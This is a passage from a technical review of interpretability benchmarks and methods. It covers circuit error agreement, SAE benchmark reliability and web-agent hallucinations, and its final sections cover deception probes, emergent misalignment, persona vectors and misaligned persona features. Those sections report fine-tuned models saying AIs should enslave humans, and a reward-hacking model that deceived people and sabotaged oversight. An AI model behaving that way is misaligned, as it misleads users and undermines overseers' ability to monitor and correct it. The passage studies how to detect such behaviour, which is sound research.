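DAS does best, unsurprisingly, since its training maximises the quantity that the benchmark measures. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer because both went through the same selection. SAE features do worse than neurons in all four columns, so training an SAE brought no gain for variables that a researcher can already name.

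Patching the whole activation reaches 100% for the answer's letter at the best layer, but this is most likely a late layer where the activation already holds the finished answer, so the score doesn't show which units hold it. Small gaps between best-layer scores also mean little, because each MIB score comes from one training run. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), which tests another method on MIB, also uses single runs, but it repeated one experiment three times and found a spread of ±0.9 points. It also adds a control that MIB's baselines lack, a random set of directions with the same number of dimensions.

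Training can exaggerate an effect, too. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Arora and colleagues, scores methods on linguistic tasks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares CausalGym's published DAS scores with the effect of patching the whole activation. The median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times as large at every model size, even though patching the whole activation transfers everything that patching a few directions could. After subtracting the score on a control task with arbitrary labels, DAS scored higher only in the two smallest of nine models. MIB counts right answers instead of measuring effect size, so this inflation may matter less there, but it would be sensible to add a control with arbitrary labels.

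An average accuracy also does not show which prompts an explanation covers. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) identifies them by training DAS and then patching between every pair of sampled prompts in both directions. Prompts that can exchange values both ways form groups on which the proposed variable holds. The hypothesis explains the remaining prompts poorly, so they are a good place to look for a second mechanism.

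### Non-linear methods and the missing carry

The carry scores are low for every kind of unit, and on Gemma-2 they are at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may encode it in a curved way that straight directions can't capture.

In the 2025 competition, Hirlimann and colleagues extended DAS with non-linear functions. One version passes the features through a small neural network during training, and a simpler version applies only a squashing function (tanh). Arad and colleagues report large gains on Llama-3.1. The average score for a city's country rose from 58% to 70% with either version, and the average for its language rose from 63% to 72%. For the position of a multiple-choice answer, the neural-network version raised the average from 77% to 81%. On the carry, the tanh version scored 53% against 54% for DAS, and the neural-network version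 has no score. The second explanation is therefore still possible, but these results don't support it.

More flexible methods can appear to find variables that the model never computes. If an activation contains the digits 7 and 5, for example, a flexible enough map could work out the carry itself. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, unlimited maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. With such maps, even a perfect IIA would be worthless as evidence. Hirlimann and colleagues' maps are far from unlimited, and the more flexible version did hardly better than the simpler one, which is mildly reassuring. Still, Arad and colleagues want more controls before anyone concludes that the variables are really in the model.

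### RAVEL: changing one fact and leaving the others alone

MIB takes its facts about cities from an older benchmark, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each. *RAVEL* tests whether an intervention changes the attribute it targets and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if a researcher patches the "continent" units from a sentence about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still answer "French" when asked what people there speak.

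Cause is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as intended. Iso is the share in which another attribute keeps its value, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is their mean:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Patching the whole activation changes nearly everything about the city, so it satisfies the first demand and fails the second. On entities that were not in the training data, it scored 40.5%, compared with 39.5% for principal components, 48.6% for SAE features, 52.2% for neurons and 56.5% for DAS. An intervention that changed nothing would score about 50%, with an Iso near 100% and a Cause near 0, so principal components and SAE features did no better on this measure than leaving the model unchanged.

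The two demands conflict. As Huang and colleagues let a method patch more dimensions, Cause generally rose and Iso fell. With ordinary DAS, patching the continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. When they trained DAS on both demands together, the score rose to 60.1% on new entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompt wordings. Iso also depended on the layer. For a city's country, it rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

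Country and language stayed entangled under all five supervised methods, as did latitude and longitude. This suggests that the entanglement is a property of the model (Llama-2 7B) rather than a weakness of one method. Correcting a wrong country in this model is likely to change the language too. RAVEL thus measures a small trade-off between facts about a single entity.

### What SAEBench measures

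Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a broader test for SAEs alone. It has eight metrics:

- Reconstruction: replace an activation with the SAE's version of it and see how much the model's predictions suffer.
- Automated interpretability: a language model describes a feature from examples, then uses the description to predict which other texts activate it.
- Sparse probing: train a probe for a concept, such as a profession, on only the one to five most relevant features.
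- Feature absorption: look for features with arbitrary gaps. A "starts with S" feature might be active on 95% of words with S and silent on the rest, because more specific features have taken those over.
- RAVEL, with SAE features as the units.
- Unlearning: suppress biology features and check that the model gets worse at biology questions but not at others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): train a probe for profession on data where profession and gender coincide, then ablate the features most tied to gender and see whether the probe improves.
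- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): ablate the features that matter most for one class and subtract the average damage to the other classes' probes from the damage to its own.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did best on five of the metrics, although they reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other designs. Better reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features are more useful.

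### Chanin's audit

Researchers choose which SAE designs to adopt based on small differences on the benchmark, so the benchmark needed testing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of its evaluations in three ways.

The first test scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the runs is noise. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs scored once each must differ by about 3.93s for the gap to be reliable at the 95% level. For TPP with 50 ablated features, the average score was 0.094 and s was 0.021, so the smallest reliable difference was 0.083. A second SAE scored once would therefore need more than 0.177, nearly twice the average, to be reliably better.

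The second test followed SAEs through training. For all four SAEs of clearly different designs, TPP scores with 50 or more ablated features got worse as training went on. SCR scores at the standard setting of ten features got worse for two of the four. Judged only by these falling scores, an SAE with less training would be better.

Chanin then trained four similar variants with three seeds each to see how much of the variation in a score came from the variant. Only seven of the 34 metrics, counting each setting separately, reliably separated the variants: four measures from the reconstruction group, RAVEL's Disentangle score, and two settings of sae-probes. Sae-probes is a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets, where the original uses five. On nine metrics, a different variant scored best with each seed, though with so few variants this would often happen by chance.

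For the third test, Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so each SAE's true quality could be measured directly. Across 35 SAEs, sparse probing scores tracked true quality fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 at the standard setting. TPP's correlation at its standard setting was about zero. SCR's was 0.65 with ten ablated features but −0.64 with 500, and even with ten it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The test could not include RAVEL or automated interpretability because they need real text or a real model.

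| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Share of variation due to the variant | Chanin's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.008 | 25% | report |
| RAVEL Disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 | 25% | report |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 16% | report |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 5% | report |
| RAVEL Cause | 0.676 | 0.075 | 2% | avoid |
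| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 | 9% | avoid |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 | 5% | avoid |

Chanin considers sae-probes and the reconstruction measures the most reliable of the metrics that survived, but three quarters of the variation in sae-probes scores among similar SAEs was noise. RAVEL's Disentangle score, which is the average of its Cause and Iso scores, also survived, though neither component did. Cause and Iso each had a standard deviation of almost 0.02 between runs, compared with 0.001 for their average, so a gain in one must have come with a nearly equal loss in the other. The balance between changing the target attribute and leaving the others unchanged is therefore much less stable than the overall score.

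The audit also weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five metrics on which they did best. The audit is itself limited, because the training tests used only one language model and three seeds per variant is a bare minimum.

### Reading a failure off a named feature

Suppose a model tends to fail when an SAE feature with a suggestive name is active. The name usually comes from automated interpretability, which tests whether a description predicts when the feature is active. Even a name that scores well on this test is little evidence of what the feature does. Chanin tested this by shuffling an SAE's decoder, the part that turns features back into activations, so that every feature was active on the same texts as before but wrote the wrong direction into the model. The interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An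 SAE with random weights still scored 0.694 on interpretability.

An inactive feature is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. If absorption has left gaps in a "medical advice" feature, the model may be handling medical advice while the feature is off. The feature may also be specific to one SAE. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features.

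Before attributing a failure to a feature, a researcher should ablate the feature on the failing prompts and check whether the answers improve and whether answers to related questions stay the same. The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small failed the first check because removing it didn't fix the errors. Repeating the search with a second SAE, and with plain neurons selected on the same data, is also worthwhile. If the feature passes, the researcher can use it as the hypothesis that DAS requires, then test the variable directly with DAS, using random directions and arbitrary labels as controls. MIB's scores don't measure how well this works on failures because its causal variable track excludes prompts that the model gets wrong.

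## Testing whether a circuit explains the model's errors

MIB's causal variable track drops every prompt the model gets wrong, along with any prompt paired with a counterfactual the model gets wrong. The filter removes little for Llama-3.1, which gets 96% of the addition prompts right. Gemma-2 gets only 65% right, so the filter removes about a third of its prompts before anyone tests a variable. Mueller and colleagues mention explaining failures as a possible extension of the track.

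MIB's circuit track includes wrong answers, but its scores average over all prompts. Suppose GPT-2 small favours the right name by 3 points on the 99,116 sentences it gets right, and the wrong name by 0.5 points on the 884 it gets wrong. A circuit that favours the right name by 3 points on every sentence repeats none of the errors, yet its faithfulness is 1.01, close to the perfect score of 1 (if m is 0 for the fully ablated model).

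### Correct agreement and error agreement

Zhang and colleagues instead score each circuit twice, once on the prompts the model gets right and once on those it gets wrong. The model and the circuit both choose from a fixed list of candidate answers. Let M(x) be the model's choice on prompt x, C(x) the circuit's choice and y(x) the right answer:

A_ok = share of prompts with C(x) = M(x), among those where M(x) = y(x)

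A_err = share of prompts with C(x) = M(x), among those where M(x) ≠ y(x)

A_ok is *correct agreement* and A_err is *error agreement*. A circuit agrees with the model on an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. If the right option is B and the model chooses C, a circuit that chooses either B or D disagrees with the model. To distinguish these two cases, the paper suggests also reporting the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives any wrong answer.

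A circuit that always outputs the right answer has a correct agreement of 100% and an error agreement of 0%. On the name task, which has two candidates, a circuit that picks at random scores about 50% on both measures.

The study covers three groups of tasks. The first is the name task in GPT-2 small. The second is the docstring task, in which a four-layer model reads a Python function with partly written documentation and must choose the next argument from 14 candidates. It's wrong on 3,536 of 10,000 prompts. The third group is six pairs of models and tasks from MIB, which cover science questions for three models and subtraction for Llama-3.1. The models make between 56 and 271 errors on these test sets.

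### How many errors the circuits repeat

The table gives agreement in percent for circuits from four sources: earlier manual work, ACDC, EAP-IG and edge pruning.

| Task and circuit | Correct, mean ablation | Errors, mean ablation | Correct, resample ablation | Errors, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, manual (26 heads) | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| Names, ACDC (402 edges) | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
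| Names, EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Names, edge pruning (about 260 edges) | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |
| Docstring, manual (8 heads) | 77.1 | 35.8 | 47.2 | 38.9 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 67.7 | 53.3 | 71.7 | 56.3 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG (500 edges) | 65.6 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

On the name task under mean ablation, the circuits preserve 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. On most sentences where GPT-2 small picks the wrong name, the circuits pick the right one. The best circuit, from EAP-IG, contains a fifth of the model's edges but still fails to reproduce more than half of the errors.

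The search objective does not explain the low error agreement. The three automatic methods were optimized to match the full model's output probabilities, whether the model was right or wrong, with no separate reward for correct answers. Optimal ablation, which has the same target, lowered the manual circuit's error agreement further, to 10.0%.

Ordinary faithfulness scores do not reveal these problems. The manual name circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 under mean ablation. On the docstring task, the study tested four circuits, including a second, smaller one from ACDC. Their faithfulness under mean ablation was 1.017, 0.990, 0.729 and 0.651, and their error agreement was 35.8%, 37.2%, 53.3% and 69.4% respectively, so error agreement rose as faithfulness fell. Four circuits are too few to establish a rule, but choosing by faithfulness here would have meant picking one of the two circuits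 with the lowest error agreement.

The MIB results are milder. For Gemma-2 on the challenging science questions, a circuit with 1% of the model's edges preserved 80.3% of correct choices and 54.4% of errors. The method's CMD on that task looked excellent, at 0.05.

### Where the gap shrinks

The gap between a circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers and on errors can shrink without the circuit improving. Switching the manual docstring circuit from mean to resample ablation cuts the gap from 41.3 points to 8.2, but mainly because agreement on correct answers falls from 77.1% to 47.2%. The EAP-IG docstring circuit is more encouraging. Under both ablations, it repeats the model's errors at least as often as its correct answers, though it still disagrees with the model on about a third of each.

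Part of the gap may also come from close decisions rather than from errors as such. Models often make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal scores, and any small disturbance can then change which answer wins. Zhang and colleagues tested this by pairing each error with a correct answer that the model preferred by a similar margin. For Llama-3.1 on the challenging science questions, with 2% of the edges, the circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching, below its 54.9% agreement on errors. That circuit therefore had trouble with close decisions in general, including those the model got right.

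Close decisions can't explain the gap on the name task. Matching kept 805 of the 884 errors there, and the manual circuit under mean ablation still preserved 94.9% of the close correct choices but only 14.8% of the close errors, so this circuit favours the right answer. Matching reduced EAP-IG's gap under resample ablation from 46.4 points to 21.6. Gemma-2 still had gaps of 15 to 21 points on the easy science questions at medium circuit sizes. For subtraction, matching left only 20 errors, too few to conclude much.

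### Attempts to recover the errors

Including more errors in the prompts used to find a circuit doesn't always close the gap. Errors made up 38.4% of these prompts for Gemma-2's circuits on the challenging science questions, and the gap was still there. The table shows four other attempts, with percent agreement before and after each one.

| Change | Error agreement | Correct agreement |
|---|---|---|
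| Give errors half the total weight (ACDC, names) | 9.3 → 37.0 | 98.7 → 91.0 |
| Search on 500 errors and 500 correct sentences (ACDC, names) | 9.3 → 44.2 | 98.7 → 91.4 |
| Add a fitted constant to each answer option's score (Qwen-2.5, science questions) | 38.5 → 62.8 | 59.3 → 70.3 |
| Add selected head outputs to the manual circuit (names) | 14.2 → 75.1 | 99.3 → 98.9 |

The downside of the first two is larger than it looks because errors are so rare. In 100,000 ordinary name sentences, giving errors half the weight would recover about 245 errors but lose about 7,600 correct agreements.

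Adding constants to the circuit's answer scores improved both numbers, though on only 169 questions. This suggests that the circuit had lost some of Qwen's general preference for certain options. But the constants only adjust the circuit's output, so they don't explain where in the model the preference comes from.

As another remedy, the team computed the replacement values for ablated parts from error sentences, and error agreement on the name task rose. But a similar trick, shifting every score towards the repeated name, recovered at least as many errors with about the same trade-off. Higher error agreement is therefore not enough to show that a circuit contains the mechanism behind the errors.

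### The extended name circuit

The last row of the table needed a search through 3,574 possible additions to the manual circuit, each of which restores one head's output at one token position. Gradients gave a shortlist, and the search then tested candidates exactly, scoring each circuit by:

J = A_err − 8 · max(0, L − 0.005) − λP

L is the loss of correct agreement compared with the original circuit, P is the average number of added outputs per sentence, and λ sets the weight given to size. A circuit could lose half a percentage point of correct agreement without penalty. After pruning, 63 additions remained, so the extension is more than twice the size of the circuit it extends.

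Zhang and colleagues then froze it and tested it on 26,000 new sentences.

| | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors repeated, of 225 | 32 (14.2%) | 169 (75.1%) |
| Correct answers repeated, of 25,775 | 25,605 (99.3%) | 25,499 (98.9%) |
| All answers repeated, of 26,000 | 25,637 (98.6%) | 25,668 (98.7%) |

The extended circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors than the original circuit, but it matches the model on 106 fewer of the sentences the model gets right, a net gain of 31 sentences. Overall agreement therefore hardly changes, although the original circuit misses most of the model's errors and the extended one reproduces three quarters of them.

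Any addition makes a circuit more like the full model, so the extension should be compared with random additions of the same structure. Those reached between 17.3% and 41.3% error agreement, with a median of 29.3%. Shifting the original circuit's scores towards the repeated name, by an amount that gave the same correct agreement as the extension, reached only 20.4%. The choice of heads therefore matters. The extension also raised error agreement under resample ablation, from 40.9% to 60.9%, and correct agreement rose too. But on a separate set of 5,200 sentences, it lost 0.85 points of correct agreement under mean ablation, more than the half point the search allowed.

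### How the omitted heads produce the wrong name

An attention head forms a *query* at its own position and compares it with a *key* at each earlier position. It then copies information mostly from the positions whose keys match best. The omitted heads can cause an error by changing either the query or the keys.

In "Courtney gave a bone to", the change to the queries works like this:

1. In the original circuit, suppressing heads at the end of the sentence read from the second "Courtney" that this name has occurred twice. They adjust the queries of the copying heads, which then avoid "Courtney" and copy "Sara".
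2. In the extended circuit, some of the added heads also bring in information from the object word, "bone". This alters how the suppressing heads read the repeated name.
3. The copying heads receive a different signal and attend more to "Courtney".
4. They copy "Courtney".

The two patching tests from the start of the report support this account. The altered suppression signal alone reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors, and the "snack" replacement corrected 107. In a third test, the researchers repeated the "snack" replacement but held the output of the suppressing heads fixed, and 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Most of the object's influence therefore passes through the suppressing heads, while the other 39 corrections must have come by another route.

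The change to the keys starts much earlier. Five heads in the first layer alter how the model represents the correct name at that name's own position. As a result, the copying heads retrieve it less, and the negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to, retrieve it more. In one example, this makes "Vanessa" score higher than the correct "Katie". Patching the keys at the correct name's position reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while patching them only at other positions reproduced none. Since 120 and 35 add up to more than 137, at least 18 errors can arise in either way.

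This is a fairly detailed explanation of natural errors, but it applies to only 137 of the 225 errors. Another 56 fall outside the extended circuit, and the study didn't test whether similar mechanisms cause errors in other tasks.

### Looking for features that accompany failure

Researchers can also start from the failures without first building a circuit for the task. Zhang and colleagues cite Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) as a successful example. That study found that models asked to check arithmetic often pass a wrong solution if its numbers match one another, without testing the calculation itself.

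The GPT-2 small audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi shows how easily such a search can mislead. They averaged each SAE feature's activation over the last three tokens of each sentence and compared the 61 failures with the 239 successes. After a strict correction for the number of features tested, 146 features still differed significantly. The top feature, "cryptographic keys," was active on 42 failures and only three successes, and its average activation was about 56 times as high on failures.

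Nearly all of this came from one phrase, "the keys". Among the 255 sentences without that phrase, which included just 19 failures, only five features differed significantly.

That also helps explain why the feature failed its checks. The top ten features had almost the same effect size, between 2.66 and 2.93 standard deviations, so a new random sample could easily put a different one first. If several of them carry the same information about "keys", removing one leaves that information in the others. Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider this possible, but they also suggest that the harm may occur before layer 8 or that the feature may only be a side effect of reading the word. They didn't test groups of features or other layers, so the audit rules out only the simplest causal explanation.

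The audit's findings are also uncertain because it defines failure loosely. GPT-2 small may have continued many of these sentences with something like "the police" rather than either name. In that case, the heads that choose between the two names would be the wrong ones to examine. An audit like this should sort the wrong answers by type before comparing activations.

### Web agents that invent page elements

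In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a more practical failure, in which a model chooses actions that aren't available. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out 300 tasks on live websites. At each step, the prompt listed the actions available on the page and told the model to choose one. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. Across all tasks, 32.6% of the model's 2,071 actions referred to something not listed, an error the paper calls hallucination.

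A probe on the last token of the prompt could partly predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one hallucinated and one valid action, it gave the hallucinated one a higher risk score 80% of the time. In the later layers, the model's intermediate states pointed to generic labels such as "Search" and "Find". This suggests that the model selects a strategy that would suit many websites and then names an element that strategy requires, whether or not the page has one.

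Steering worked well at first. Aghzal and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations at layer 17, at the point where the model begins to name the page element. This turned 85% of the hallucinated actions into valid ones and 7% of the valid actions into hallucinations. At the original error rate, steering would reduce the number of hallucinations in 1,000 actions from 326 to about 95, and about half of those would be caused by the steering itself. An action counts as valid if it is on the list, so a corrected action may still be useless for the task. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 41 hallucinated actions, which would mean a margin of error of about ten points.

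The direction depended on the format of the prompt. When the list of actions changed from JSON to a numbered list, the same steering fixed 58%, and the probe also became less accurate.

Attempts to find the responsible parts did much worse. The best of several dozen combinations tripled the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halved that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations but broke 2.4% of the valid actions. Amplifying one MLP tenfold made the model invent elements, but these were broken strings of characters, while its natural errors were well-formed labels such as "Search make, model, or keyword". Causing an error in the right category therefore does not prove that an intervention targets the cause of the original error. Error agreement guards against this false inference by requiring the same wrong answer.

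The team also had trouble building counterfactuals. They tried to create matching pairs by deleting the action that the model had correctly chosen, but the model hallucinated in only 38% of these cases. After one more step, the two runs chose the same action just 28% of the time and were often on quite different pages, so their activations were no longer comparable. Corrupting the list with noise was also a problem because, in about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could recover it from its history. A pretrained SAE with 131,072 features didn't help either, since the features that best separated hallucinated from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

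The study examined one kind of failure in one fairly small model and found a useful warning signal and a partial correction, but no circuit. MIB's methods assume fixed prompts with matched counterfactuals, so their scores on the benchmark are weak evidence of how they would perform in this setting.

### Predicting which correct answers will break

A model can also give a right answer for a bad reason, then fail when the question changes slightly. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to detect such cases, using the top models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems. Each test item has a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. Entrants must predict whether the model will get most of the changed versions wrong.

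To produce these versions, mathematicians write each solution as a short program. For a problem that gives the three side lengths of a triangle and asks for a certain distance, the program takes the lengths as inputs and computes the distance. The organisers can then change the numbers, rename the variables, move the problem to another setting, or add typos and irrelevant facts. Some versions lack a necessary premise, and the model should notice that they have no solution.

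Such changes can make even strong models less accurate. On single problems chosen as examples, rephrasing lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typos lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These examples don't show how common such drops are.

The plan is to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 training and 240 test items. The score is accuracy. In early trials with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where guessing would give 50%, a probe on the last input token reached 58.4% and a classifier using the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69.2%. Both results varied by 7 to 10 points between test folds, so the probe may not be better than guessing, and the classifier may not be better than the probe. The workshop is scheduled for December 11, 2026, according to the AIMO Interpretability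 Challenge website.

The competition is a welcome test on difficult problems, but an entry could win without explaining why a model's answers are fragile. The rules allow token probabilities and other black-box statistics as well as activations. The validation data also include every type of model in the test set, so an entry could do well by learning which models are fragile in general. Štefánik and colleagues plan to report accuracy for each model separately, which should help to expose this. Even an accurate prediction that an answer is fragile would not identify which part of the model makes it fragile.

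### A reporting checklist

An evaluation of how well a circuit explains errors should report the items below. The first five largely follow Zhang and colleagues' recommendations, and the others come from the controls and difficulties described above.

- **How answers count.** Give the candidate answers and the rule for ties. Sort prompts into right and wrong by the full model's answers, once, and use the same split for every circuit.
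- **The number of errors.** State it for both the search data and the test data. With seven errors, a single one changes error agreement by 14 points.
- **Both agreement rates.** Show correct and error agreement separately, with confidence intervals. If there are more than two candidates, add how often the circuit makes a different mistake.
- **Several circuit sizes.** A gap at one size may vanish at another, or may close only because correct agreement has collapsed.
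- **The ablation.** Name it, and repeat the test with at least one other kind.
- **Close decisions.** Compare errors with correct answers that the model preferred by a similar margin, and say how many errors the matching kept.
- **Simple rivals.** Test random circuits or additions of the same size, and a constant shift towards the wrong answer that costs the same correct agreement.
- **Gains and losses in prompts.** Percentages hide how few errors there are. If anyone tuned the circuit on errors, count on new data.
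- **Patching in both directions.** Show on how many errors the proposed cause produces the same wrong answer, and on how many its removal restores the right one. List the errors that the account leaves out.

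## Detecting a known kind of misbehaviour from activations

Tracing an error through a circuit requires matched prompts and a short list of candidate answers. Researchers have neither for lying, flattery and malicious advice, since a model can lie about anything and in any words. But people can recognise these failures, so researchers can collect examples and train a detector on them that reads the model's activations as it answers. Detectors for many traits together give a profile of a model. The profile's usefulness depends on whether the detectors work on cases unlike their training examples, which lie-detection benchmarks test directly.

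### Building a detector

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced a deception probe in 2025 that many later studies reuse. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train it, and the whole procedure has five steps:

1. Collect contrasting examples. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and another tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. Researchers insert the same reply after both, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", and ignore its last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true.
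2. Compute a direction. As with steering, the simplest is a difference of averages, here deceptive minus honest, which gives a vector v. A probe instead learns the weights that best separate the two sets.
3. Score new activations. For an activation h, the score is h · v / ‖v‖, usually averaged over the tokens of the answer.
4. Set a threshold. A common choice is the score that flags 1% of replies to ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca.
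5. Test the detector on other kinds of case, such as lies that nobody told the model to tell.

The usual measure for the last step is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to score honest answers above lies. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so unlike the AUROC, it depends on the threshold for flagging an answer.

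Small mistakes in the fourth step can change a result a lot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

### Emergent misalignment

Detectors for broad traits became more important when researchers found that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated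 to coding, while the original model gave none. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was stronger in a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to about 50% of the questions.

The same training with secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly requested it for a purpose such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters, as well as the content of its answers. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on code would not notice the wider change.

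### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring such changes with *persona vectors*, directions in activation space that represent character traits such as evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination. They started from a plain-language description of the trait, prompted the model to show or avoid it, and took the difference between the average activations in the two cases, as in the second step above. Steering with the vector strengthens or weakens the trait. Auditors also use steering to make models more honest, though it can change other behaviours too.

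According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along one of the vectors and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. Even training on maths problems with invalid solutions made models more "evil". Chen and colleagues also projected training data onto the vectors before training, and *Concept Influence* (2026) credits this method with identifying data that will produce a given persona. This is more useful than a correlation measured after training, because a developer can still remove the data.

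Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, used persona vectors to build a much larger profile, covering 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge model scored how strongly each trait showed, from 0 to 100, with and without steering. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained at most 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and intractable if steering barely raised it or the method found no usable vector. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen3-8B but only seven in gpt-oss-20b.

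In such a profile, failure to extract a vector for a trait is poor evidence that the model lacks the trait. Gpt-oss-20b refused to write the "evil" examples, so there was nothing to contrast with the harmless ones. But when Zeng and colleagues took an "evil" vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and added it to the original, the original showed the trait. Steering can also bring out a trait that may never appear in ordinary use.

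A vector's name can also be too broad. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted the "evil" texts used for extraction into four types and found that two were rare: attacks on people who had challenged the speaker, and harm justified by moral ideals. A vector built from this set of texts may fail to detect a model that does harm for what it presents as a good cause.

Prediction may also depend on the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Drake and Eberstadt on insecure code and a 32-billion-parameter model. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the weights, moved the model towards the misaligned persona, but full fine-tuning on the same data did not. A monitor that measures only the persona direction could therefore miss changes from full fine-tuning.

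### OpenAI's misaligned persona features

Persona vectors require someone to name the trait first. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead looked for whatever had changed inside GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning. They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the model's middle layer, to compare the model's activations on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, they kept the ten that best controlled misalignment when used for steering.

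The strongest of these features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. The proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Training on bad answers strengthens the characters that make such answers more likely, which also makes the model more likely to show the rest of those characters' behaviour.

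The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. That is less impressive than it sounds, since the team had ranked the features by their activity in nine of those misaligned models. Two other results are better evidence of prediction:

- With only 5% bad examples in the training data, the feature was already clearly more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.
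- A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored 0% on the misalignment questions, but the feature was more active in it. Other tests found that this model deceived people more and sabotaged oversight.

Wang and colleagues also drew up misalignment profiles. Steering towards the toxic persona increased illegal recommendations but not false facts, while steering towards a "sarcasm/satire" feature did produce false facts. Models trained on obviously bad advice had more activity in a "sarcasm in fiction" feature and gave more absurd answers, though this comparison used one training run per dataset. No fine-tuned model's profile matched that of any single feature, so a real model's profile probably reflects several features.

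The team calls this a relatively easy audit because they knew the misbehaviour in advance, a grader could spot it, and the fine-tuning was short. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the misalignment questions, the four most relevant features were still in the top 100. But picking out those four by steering would again require a test for the known misbehaviour.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. Screening training data by content alone could therefore raise false alarms.

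### The kinds of lie in Liars' Bench

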